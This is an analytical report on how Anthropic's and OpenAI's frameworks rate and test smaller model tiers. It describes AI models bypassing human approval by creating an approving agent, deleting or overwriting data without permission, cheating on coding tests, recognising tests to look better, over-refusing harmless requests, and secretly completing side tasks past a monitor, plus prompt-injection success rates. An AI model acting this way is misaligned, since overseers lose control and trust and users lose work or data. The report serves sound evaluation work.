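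Between reports, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has publicly analyzed. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has analyzed. The analysis can appear in a system card, which Anthropic publishes with each major release even when the policy requires no analysis.

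Anthropic compares a new model with the strongest model it has already analyzed, so the order of release matters. If it has analyzed a flagship that scores 100 on some measure of ability, a new small model that scores 90 would not require an analysis, even if the previous small model scored only 40. A new flagship that scored 130 probably would, and a small model could then reach 120 without requiring one. Haiku 5.5 is a real example. It scored far higher than Haiku 4.5 on computer use and coding, but Anthropic had already analyzed the stronger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

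The rule is reasonable because a model that can do no more than an earlier one is unlikely to create a new kind of danger, and expensive tests are better used on a model that might. But the rule doesn't account for who can use an ability or what it costs. If an ability moves from a model that only vetted organizations can use to one that anyone can use for ten cents per million tokens, many more people have it, even though the most capable model is no stronger than before.

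The Risk Report should reveal such changes because it covers all the public models together, but it can come late. A model released the day after a report's coverage date would be left out of that report, which might appear up to 30 days later, and the next report might not come for another six months. A small model could therefore go seven months without a required analysis, which is a long time given that OpenAI's middle tier overtook the company's previous flagship on a hacking test within three months. In practice, the system card provides an analysis in the meantime, but Anthropic decides how much testing goes into it.

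Anthropic must compare each new model with the last one for which it published an analysis, so it could not avoid the rule for long by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. If it released five slightly better models without analyzing any of them, it would have to compare the fifth with that same earlier model, and the total improvement might well be significant.

The policy does not define "significantly", and Anthropic itself decides whether the term applies. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. He also argues that the change from the 2025 policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic argues that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. This is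 a fair reason to leave the choice of tests open, but a less convincing one for leaving "significantly" undefined, since Anthropic already combines many tests into a capability index and could define the term as a number of points on that index.

Earlier commitments were more specific. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company once had to repeat its evaluations every three months. It finished one round three days late and lengthened the interval to six months in the next version, partly to avoid rushed testing. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic also promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Unlike the current rule, that promise compares new models with a fixed one. Smaller tiers improve every year and would eventually exceed Opus 4.5, but Anthropic could exempt them by not counting them as frontier models.

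It is also unclear whether "more capable" means more capable overall or in any one field. Sonnet 5 beat two Opus models under most conditions of a test on virus shells but trailed them on most other tasks. A result like that might require an analysis if each field counts separately, but never would if only overall ability counts.

Anthropic's policy has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, although the Claude tiers differ most in hacking ability. Anthropic still tests its models for this ability and restricts access to Mythos, but Claude models have no formal cyber rating to compare with OpenAI's High or Critical.

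### What the smaller tiers get from a family-wide report

Anthropic expects to analyze similar models together in its Risk Reports, provided that it justifies each grouping. This avoids repetition and suits risks that depend on the whole line-up. An attacker can choose among all the public models, so judging each one separately may miss what the models can do in combination.

Grouping models can also hide differences between them. If Anthropic put Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in one group because all three have the same safeguards against biological misuse, a reader might not learn that their hacking abilities differ greatly. Anthropic would need to justify the grouping separately for each risk, because a grouping that makes sense for one risk may not make sense for another.

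Small models could also benefit from the outside scrutiny that a flagship attracts. The policy guarantees an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, calls this threshold "a very high bar". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, can also request a review.

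A Haiku model is unlikely to cross that threshold before an Opus or Mythos model does. But the guaranteed review covers every section of the Risk Report, so once a flagship crosses the threshold, outside experts would also see the unredacted analysis of the smaller tiers. Until then, Anthropic's policy commits the company only to "work toward" regular external review.

### Which models OpenAI's framework covers

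OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas of capability and sets High and Critical thresholds for each.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help |
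| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

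OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI compares the help a model gives in biology with the tools available in 2021, and the help it gives researchers with their work in 2024. These baselines do not change when OpenAI releases a stronger model. If Luna gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, it reaches High even if Sol gives much more. As small models improve, more of them will reach the same threshold.

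OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report addresses the risk. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any distilled model whose ability has increased unexpectedly. OpenAI can therefore leave out a small model if it has some basis for expecting the model to be weak.

OpenAI also planned for more frequent releases by using two levels of testing. It runs quick automated tests on each model and periodically does deeper investigations to check that those tests still work. This is a practical way to handle a family with several tiers, but it works only if OpenAI repeats the deeper investigations often enough, because a quick test that was a good guide to one generation may be too easy for the next.

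### The GPT‑4.1 case

OpenAI released GPT‑4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, to developers in April 2025, a day before it published the current Preparedness Framework. It published no system card for any of them, on the grounds that GPT‑4.1 was not a frontier model.

Critics, including a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that outsiders rely mainly on system cards to learn what a company has tested. They also pointed out that GPT‑4.1 outperformed OpenAI's earlier models on some tasks, particularly coding. OpenAI replied the following month that GPT‑4.1 was no more intelligent than its o3 model and introduced no new ways of using a model, so it did not raise the same safety questions as a frontier model. The company also began publishing some safety results for its models on a website.

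OpenAI's reply is a reasonable argument for skipping the most expensive tests, since a model weaker than o3 in every dangerous field would not need its own investigation of the worst things it could do. But it does not justify publishing nothing, because outsiders could not check whether GPT‑4.1 was weaker in those fields, and a comparison of abilities does not show how often a model gives harmful answers or follows instructions hidden in a web page.

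Anthropic faced a similar choice six months later with Haiku 4.5, which it also described as "not a frontier model". It skipped the government partner tests it had arranged for some larger models and ran no trials with human participants, but it still published a 39-page card with results on refusals, political bias, cheating on coding tasks and dangerous abilities. The comparison with GPT‑4.1 suggests that a company can scale back testing of a small model and still publish the results.

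OpenAI has since changed its practice. Its card for GPT‑5.6 covers Sol, Terra and Luna and rates each in every tracked field, but it does not report every test for every tier. For example, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break its content rules after release by having it write the final replies in real conversations with GPT‑5.5, but ran this test only on Sol. Readers of a family-wide card therefore have to check which models each result covers.

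### How the ratings have moved down the tiers

The table lists some of the main ratings since May 2025. The ASL‑3 and CB‑1 entries are comparable because Anthropic uses ASL‑3 protections for models it treats as CB‑1.

| Date | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL‑3 |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL‑2 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL‑3 |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL‑2 |
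| May 2026 | GPT‑5.5 Instant | High, the first of OpenAI's Instant models to get this rating |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Treated as CB‑1 |
| July 2026 | GPT‑5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry |
| September 2026 | GPT‑6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Treated as CB‑1 |
| November 2026 | GPT‑6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical in cybersecurity |

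Strong protections against biological misuse reached the Sonnet tier about four months after Opus, and the Haiku tier about a year after that. The second gap was longer partly because Anthropic released no new Haiku model between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, and so had no new model in that tier to rate.

OpenAI's Critical rating spread to a cheaper tier much faster. OpenAI gave the rating to Astra on 1 September, and Sol had it by 17 November, eleven weeks later, according to CoinGape's report on GPT‑6.2. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra, so the rating was no longer limited to the most expensive tier.

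### Why Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 got different ratings

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day with different safeguards, and an uplift trial helps explain why. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use one of the models with its safeguards removed. Experts then graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
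|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1.0× |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7× |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5× |

Opus 4 produced a gain of 38 points over the internet-only group, compared with 17 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied ASL‑3 as a precaution. It was satisfied that Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold.

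The trial is a good example of testing each tier separately. Testing Sonnet 4 gave Anthropic evidence that ordinary safeguards were enough for that model, but it would have missed the more serious result if it hadn't also tested Opus 4. The trial measured written plans, not laboratory work, so the scores don't show how much either model would have helped someone make a weapon.

### How Haiku 4.5 stayed at ASL‑2

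Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force when Haiku 4.5 came out, required the company to determine before release which ASL standard each model needed. Its two most recent models at the time, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both had ASL‑3 safeguards. Because Haiku 4.5 was "a smaller class of model", Anthropic used only automated tests and looked for evidence that the model did not need the same protection.

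Anthropic compared Haiku 4.5 mainly with Sonnet 4, which had ASL‑2 safeguards. Higher scores mean greater ability.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DNA and protein sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Planning gene cloning | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Reading scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
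| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software problems | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking challenges | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Haiku 4.5 was weaker on most of these tests, but it was clearly ahead on one of the two long virology tasks, where its score was closer to Opus 4.1's (0.85) than to Sonnet 4's. It also did slightly better than earlier models on the hardest part of a test about getting dangerous DNA orders past DNA manufacturers' checks.

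Anthropic attributed Haiku's lead on the virology task mainly to the part about designing genetic sequences. Haiku did very badly on the same part of the other virology task, so Anthropic concluded that it was not reliably good at this work. That conclusion is sensible because a person planning an attack would need the model to work on more than one problem. Haiku did not score below Sonnet 4 on every test, so the rating depended on an overall judgment.

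For software, the threshold was 50 percent on 45 hard problems, and Haiku solved 36.6 percent on average. If those problems are a random sample of similar work, the standard error is at most about 7 points, which puts Haiku at least about 1.9 standard errors below the threshold. This supports the rule-out, though not by a wide margin.

Anthropic was careful in other ways when it tested Haiku 4.5, trying several versions of the model and reporting the strongest one's results, as it later did with Sonnet 5. The weakness was that Anthropic assumed from the start that Haiku, as a model in a small class, needed less protection. It set out to confirm this and did not run the kind of trial that had exposed the difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. This was reasonable for a model that resembled Sonnet 4 on most tests, but would be much less reasonable for a small model that had caught up with a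 recent flagship.

A year later, Anthropic treated the far stronger Haiku 5.5 as CB‑1.

### A rating belongs to a version

Companies can also change a model without changing its name. On 6 August, four weeks after the general release of GPT‑5.6, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT. Its programming tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product kept the July versions, so for a time two different models named GPT‑5.6 Sol were in use.

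OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports a new set of tests for both models. OpenAI gave them the same ratings as the July versions: High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. It measured dangerous abilities at the highest reasoning effort, to find the most the models could do. It tested for harmful answers at the lowest setting in the product, because most people use the models that way.

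Using different settings for the two kinds of test makes sense because a capability rating has to account for the rare user who pushes the model as hard as possible, while a rate of harmful answers should reflect what most users see. But the harmful-answer results may not hold at high effort, where the model does far more thinking before it replies.

The update did not include Terra, so Terra's July ratings still applied. An August record of the GPT‑5.6 family's ratings would have needed a separate entry for each version, with its release date and the products that used it.

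### How one label can cover unequal models

OpenAI's two thresholds divide each field into three broad bands, and models within a band can differ widely in capability. The High band for cybersecurity ranges from models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets to models that fall just short of breaking into many of the best-defended systems on their own. Sol and Luna are both in this band, although Sol scored higher on the capture-the-flag tasks and did better at writing exploits.

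Models can also reach the same threshold with different capabilities. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can carry out whole attacks, or if it can find and exploit useful flaws automatically. One model might be good at moving through a company's network, while another is good at finding bugs in source code. They would have the same rating but need different safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged such differences in July, when it gave all three GPT‑5.6 models the same ratings but adapted the safeguards to "each model’s capability profile".

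The same problem affects CB‑1. Anthropic treats both Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as CB‑1 models, which means it considers strong protections appropriate for both. The shared label does not mean the two models would be equally useful to someone trying to make a weapon. Haiku 5.5 scored below even the older Opus 5 on automated tests about known biological weapons.

More thresholds would make the labels more precise, but they would also create more borderline cases. Suppose a test has a standard error of 5 points. Thresholds at 40 and 80 percent leave a wide range of scores that clearly belong in the middle band. With a threshold every 10 points, every score would be within one standard error of a threshold, so chance would often decide the label. It is better to keep a few broad levels and publish each tier's scores beside its rating.

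### Precautionary and demonstrated ratings

Companies often say that they are "treating" a model as High or CB‑1 when they have not found that it crossed the threshold. This precautionary rating means that the company could not confidently rule out the ability, or thought that adding safeguards was easier than settling the question. A demonstrated rating is based on evidence that the model has the ability.

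Precaution can be the right choice even when a model probably falls short. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, H the harm that safeguards would prevent in that case, and C their cost, including lost sales and blocked legitimate work. The safeguards are worth having if

p × H > C

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and safeguards would lower the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster by 1 in 5,000. The safeguards would then prevent an average of $40 million of harm a year. If they cost $2 million a year, they are worth having whenever p, the chance that the model has the ability, is above 5 percent. A company that reasoned this way would give the same label to a model with a 6 percent chance of having the ability and to one shown to have it.

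Sonnet 5's CB‑1 rating is precautionary. Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and it based the rating on its earlier precaution for Sonnet 4.6. A precaution taken for one model can therefore carry over to its successors without anyone showing that a model in the series passes the threshold.

This does little harm while the safeguards remain in place. But if a company later wants to relax them for a small model because they block too many legitimate users, it will need evidence that the model is below the threshold, and it may not have collected any. Anthropic says that it may analyze a threshold in less detail when it already has the safeguards required for models that cross it. That saves effort when the answer would not change the immediate decision, but the public learns less about how capable each tier is.

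Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on 7 August because its tests suggested that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company was to resume work only under stricter security controls. After more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

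The August precaution protected against the risk while OpenAI gathered evidence. The September finding then gave outsiders a much clearer idea of what Astra could do. Lower tiers are less likely to get this second stage of testing. A company gains little commercially from proving that its cheapest model is dangerous, and it can avoid the expense of testing by applying the flagship's safeguards to the whole family. A company that does this should state that the smaller model's rating is a precaution, so that nobody uses the rating as evidence of what the model can do.

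The thresholds may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing levels it first outlined in 2023. If the new version changes the threshold between High and Critical, OpenAI will have to rerate both Astra and the smaller models, and it will have few test results to work from where the earlier rating was precautionary.

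## Whether smaller models behave more or less safely

Smaller models are usually less capable than larger ones, but they are not consistently better or worse behaved. Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safety also depends on what it tends to do. For example, a model might help with a harmful request, obey a command that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or overwrite a file by accident. Researchers call a model aligned if it behaves as its developers intend.

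A model's risk depends on both its abilities and its tendencies. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic called that model its best aligned so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. For example, a small model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and causes $100 of damage each time would cause an average of 10 cents of damage per task. A large model that misbehaves a tenth as often but causes $10,000 of damage each time would average $1 per task.

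Anthropic found Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures. However, it judged the model's alignment risk to be higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low.

Some tests measure ability and tendency together. In one, a model must secretly complete a harmful side task while doing an assigned job. In a scenario Anthropic described in 2025, the user asks the model to search a set of emails for debts to friends and pay them. Separate instructions tell it to send money to one more person without making this obvious to an observer, and a second AI system watches for suspicious behavior.

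When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never succeeded on tests of this kind, and the monitor nearly always caught Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports that when the reasoning was hidden, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 percent of the time on one test and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 percent of the time. The monitor caught most of Haiku's attempts, but Haiku also often declined to try, so its low score reflects some unwillingness as well as weaker skills.

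### How an automated audit works

Anthropic's main test of how a model tends to behave is an automated audit. An investigator model receives a short description of a scenario and acts it out with the model under test. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, supply tools, invent their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for many kinds of behavior, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with fraud.

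For its audit of Haiku 4.5, Anthropic scored 830 transcripts and used Sonnet 4.5 as both investigator and judge. By June 2026 the audit had grown to about 1,450 scenarios, each run twice on Sonnet 5, and some of them gave the model real tools on isolated computers. The investigator was a Mythos-class model without the usual safety training, and Mythos Preview was the judge.

The judge scores every transcript for almost every behavior, even when the behavior is unlikely to come up. Suppose a behavior is possible in only 5 percent of scenarios. A model that scores 4 out of 10 in those scenarios and zero elsewhere averages 0.2, and a model that scores 8 averages 0.4. Both averages look negligible, although the second model behaves twice as badly in the scenarios where the behavior is possible. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a user would encounter the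 behavior.

A fair comparison also needs the same audit for each model. Anthropic left Mythos 5 out of its comparison with Sonnet 5 because it had changed the investigator since auditing Mythos 5, and the model was not available for a new audit.

### Which tiers did better

| Model | Released | Result in Anthropic's behavior tests |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Slightly better than the larger Sonnet 4.5 |
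| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Roughly comparable to the smaller Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Somewhat worse than the larger Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Better on a variety of measures than the smaller Sonnet 5 and the larger Mythos 5 |

These results don't follow the order of the tiers. Haiku 4.5 did at least as well as the tier above it, while Sonnet 5 did worse than the tiers above. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic called it the most aligned model it had audited, although Mythos is the higher tier.

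It is uncertain how much better Haiku 4.5 behaves than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The Decoder reported that its rate of misbehavior was statistically significantly lower than theirs. In the system card, Anthropic says only that Haiku scored "slightly better" than Sonnet 4.5 on overall misaligned behavior. Anthropic thought Haiku was probably a slight improvement but was not confident in such a close comparison, because Haiku often recognized that it was being tested.

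Sonnet 5's most worrying behavior was bypassing human approval. Anthropic found that it sometimes created another AI agent to approve its work, or deleted information without the confirmation the instructions required. This was rare, but slightly more common than in the more capable models.

A single ranking can also hide differences between kinds of behavior. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and looked for eight ways of misleading users, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task. Opus 5.5 did better on most of the eight. But in another test, Sonnet 5.5 was less likely than Opus 5.5 to say something under pressure that it believed to be false. It was also slightly less likely to use an answer it had found on the computer and not tell the user.

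Cheating on programming tasks is a similar case. Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 problems on which earlier models had often written code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem. It also gave the model impossible tasks, where the right response is to stop and explain why. The table shows how often each model cheated.

| Model | Problems that had tempted earlier models | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat |
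|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |

Opus 4.1, the largest model, cheated most on every measure, but whether Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 cheated more depended on the test. Instructing the models not to cheat reduced Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate on impossible tasks by 62 percent, but reduced the rate for Haiku 4.5, the smaller model, by only 23 percent.

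### What happens when a model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In Anthropic's audit of Haiku 4.5, about 9 percent of transcripts contained clear signs that the model treated the scenario as a possible test. That rate was somewhat higher than Sonnet 4.5's and over three times Opus 4.1's. An earlier version of the audit, which did not filter out unrealistic scenarios, produced a rate over seven times that of Opus 4.1. Smaller models can therefore recognize tests too, so good results from a lower tier need the same scrutiny as a flagship's.

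Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. If r is the share of tests it recognizes, then

rate when it suspects nothing = measured rate / (1 − r)

At r = 9 percent, the model's rate of misbehavior when it suspects nothing is about 10 percent higher than the rate the audit measures, so a measured 2.0 percent would become 2.2 percent. This correction is minor, but two things could make it larger.

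Models may recognize the scenarios where misbehavior is possible more often than the rest. If those make up only a fifth of the scenarios and include all the recognized ones, the recognition rate r among them is 45 percent, and the corrected rate of misbehavior is 1.8 times the measured one. In Haiku's audit, the signs of recognition came from a fairly diverse set of scenarios that tested aggressively for bad behavior, and Anthropic thought recognition probably affected most scores moderately.

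A model can also recognize a test without writing this down. Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test in 6 percent of its test runs, but Anthropic examined its internal activity and found that the model could largely tell tests from real use. If a model silently recognized 90 percent of tests and always behaved well in them, its rate of misbehavior in real use would be ten times the measured rate.

Evidence from a larger model suggests that the effect is smaller than that. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals the model used to recognize tests. Opus 4.6 then cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, while the effects on other tests were limited. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that recognition was not distorting the results much, but implied that this could change.

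Anthropic did not examine Haiku 4.5's internal activity, because it wanted to reserve that work for frontier models. It relied partly on encouraging results from examining Sonnet 4.5, which it considered similar. Those results are weak evidence about Haiku 4.5, because a smaller model may have worse tendencies than a larger one, including in how it responds to a suspected test.

One set of tests gives models an opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but it often wrote that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not publish the full results. Anthropic reasoned that good behavior under these conditions offered little reassurance, although bad behavior would still have been a warning.

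### Refusing harmful requests

In 2025, the Claude tiers differed little in how safely they responded to straightforward harmful requests. Haiku 4.5 responded safely to 99.38 percent of them, Sonnet 4.5 to 99.29 percent and Opus 4.1 to 98.76 percent. The older Haiku 3.5 did best, at 99.72 percent, but a high score can come from refusing too much. Anthropic found that Haiku 3.5 also refused 4.26 percent of harmless requests, compared with 0.02 percent for Haiku 4.5. For example, Haiku 3.5 would not tell parents about common warning signs of radicalization.

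OpenAI tested the GPT‑5.6 family on difficult conversations based on cases from real use that its existing models had not handled well. The new models performed similarly to OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, except on gore. Because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty, the error rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

The gaps between Claude tiers are wider when a model can act on a request by writing code or operating a computer. Anthropic ran 61 harmful coding requests, including some for malware, ten times each. It also gave the models control of a computer and asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission.

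| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5 refused more of the computer tasks than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did, but only by 3.1 points, or between three and four tasks out of 112. If the tasks are a random sample of harmful ones, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, which is larger than the gap. The results therefore support the claim that Haiku 5.5 refuses about as often as the larger models, but they don't show that it refuses more often. Its 23.7-point improvement over Haiku 4.5, by contrast, is about four times its standard error.

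Besides refusing harmful requests, a model should help with legitimate security work. In the June tests, Mythos Preview refused 96.21 percent of the harmful coding requests but helped with only 89.16 percent of the permitted ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 refused fewer harmful requests, 90.25 percent, but helped with 99.64 percent of the permitted ones. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37 percent and helped with 91.55 percent. On permitted requests, the gap between the two Mythos models is larger than the gap between Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, even though the Mythos models belong to the same tier. Much of this depends on which requests the developer trains a model to refuse.

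Instructions can also affect refusal rates far more than the tier does. In Anthropic's 2025 coding test, Haiku 4.5 refused 69.39 percent of malicious requests without extra instructions, and Sonnet 4.5 refused 66.94 percent. After Anthropic added safety instructions to the prompts, the rates rose to 99.17 and 95.51 percent. The instructions raised each model's rate by almost 30 points, while the gap between the models was less than 4 points in both conditions.

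This matters especially for cheap models, because businesses often build them into their own software and write the instructions themselves. Help Net Security reports that on claude.ai, a version of Anthropic's own instructions helped Haiku 5.5 respond safely to 99.71 percent of harmful requests while wrongly refusing 0.82 percent of harmless ones. But Haiku 5.5 did worse than Haiku 4.5 in longer API conversations about weapons, which were run without such instructions.

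The decline did not extend to every subject. In long conversations where a simulated user sought help with election abuses, Haiku 5.5 behaved properly 99 percent of the time through the API, which Anthropic says was the best result of any recent model it tested. A reviewer who looked only at elections would rate the smallest tier as the safest and miss its decline on weapons.

### Resisting hidden commands

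An AI agent reads emails, web pages and files. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a command in that material, such as an instruction to forward the user's private messages. The model should treat the command as text to read, not as an order from the user.

OpenAI tested the whole GPT‑5.6 family on known attacks, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Model | Attacks through connected services | Attacks through search and function calls |
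|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT‑5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT‑5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |
| GPT‑5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT‑5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |

On attacks involving function calls, which are requests that a model sends to other software, the middle tier, Terra, did best and the smallest, Luna, did worst. If the scores are the share of attacks that a model resisted, Terra failed on 5.4 percent, Sol on 9.0 percent and Luna on 10.3 percent. All three did far better than GPT‑5.4 Thinking, which failed on about 30 percent.

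The Claude 5.5 models differ more from each other. One test uses attacks from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 7.1 percent of cases against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 percent against Opus 5.5, compared with 83.2 percent against the earlier Haiku 4.5.

Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness is in operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded in 24.4 percent of cases. They succeeded in only 0.2 percent of coding cases and 4.0 percent of cases involving other tools. Anthropic markets Haiku partly for browser use, which can involve the same kind of clicking and reading. For a customer choosing a tier for that work, the 24.4 percent figure matters more than the overall one.

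Haiku 5.5 did much better against an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on earlier Claude models. Fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeded, a rate similar to that of Anthropic's most advanced models. But an attacker trained on older models may have learned to exploit weaknesses that Anthropic has since fixed, so the result is weaker evidence of how well Haiku 5.5 would resist a new attack designed for it.

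In June, individual attacks succeeded much less often against a middle-tier model than against the model one tier above. Anthropic measured this with each model able to think before acting and without extra product safeguards.

| Type of work | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.31% | 7.03% | 0.45% |
| Operating a computer | 2.25% | 7.14% | 0.82% |
| Using a web browser | 0.93% | 31.5% | 29.7% |

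Mythos 5 resisted attacks about as well as Sonnet 5 when writing code, but the browser attacks succeeded against it 32 times as often. Size cannot explain this pattern, so differences in training are a more likely explanation.

More thinking doesn't reliably make a model more resistant to attacks either. Turning off thinking in Opus 4.8 raised the success rate of attacks on its coding to 17.44 percent but lowered the rate for its browser use to 17.8 percent. A reviewer therefore has to test resistance separately for each kind of work, at the settings customers will use.

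### Damaging data by accident

Larger models seem better at avoiding accidental damage during difficult work. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a task in an environment that contains the user's changes, then checking whether the model completes the task without overwriting them. OpenAI reports that its larger models are generally better than Terra and Luna at completing complex tasks while preserving the user's changes.

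A higher combined score for completing tasks safely may reflect skill more than caution. Suppose model A completes 80 percent of its tasks and destroys data in 5 percent of those, while model B completes 50 percent and destroys data in 2 percent of those. A completes 76 percent of all tasks safely and B completes 49 percent, so A scores higher even though B is less likely to cause damage when it completes a task.

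OpenAI therefore also scores avoidance separately. Sol scored slightly below GPT‑5.5 on avoidance and matched it on the combined score. A reviewer comparing tiers needs both figures, because a model has more chances to go wrong when it finishes more work and can avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing.

OpenAI found that its newer flagship, GPT‑5.6, was more likely than GPT‑5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, including by taking actions the user had not requested, though the rates were low.

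Anthropic saw the same kind of mistake while training Sonnet 5. In one case the model overwrote a colleague's saved code fix without asking, after reasoning that the saved changes were not "real". The model knew how to use the software but misjudged what it was allowed to replace.

### Size and training date

Comparisons between products mix the effects of size and newer training. Haiku 4.5 was both smaller and newer than Opus 4.1, so either difference could explain its better behavior. Sonnet 4.5, which came out only two weeks before Haiku 4.5, is a fairer comparison, and the two behaved almost alike in the audit.

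The table uses Anthropic's October figures to compare a year's progress in the Haiku tier with the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

| Measure | Change from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 | Gap between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 17.7 points better | Haiku 3.3 points better |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 23.7 points better | Haiku 3.1 points better |
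| Hidden commands that succeed within 15 attempts | 76.1 points better | Opus 6.1 points better |

On these measures, a year of development made 5 to 12 times as much difference as the choice of tier. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic doesn't disclose the models' sizes, and Haiku 5.5 may be larger or smaller than Haiku 4.5. But it shows why a reviewer shouldn't attribute a gap between an old flagship and a new small model to size.

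GPT‑5.6 comes closer to a controlled comparison because all three tiers went on general release on the same day. The tiers differ only slightly in how well they resist hidden commands, and the differences don't follow size, since Terra was the best at resisting attacks through search and function calls. But OpenAI may have trained each tier differently, so even these results can't isolate the effect of size.

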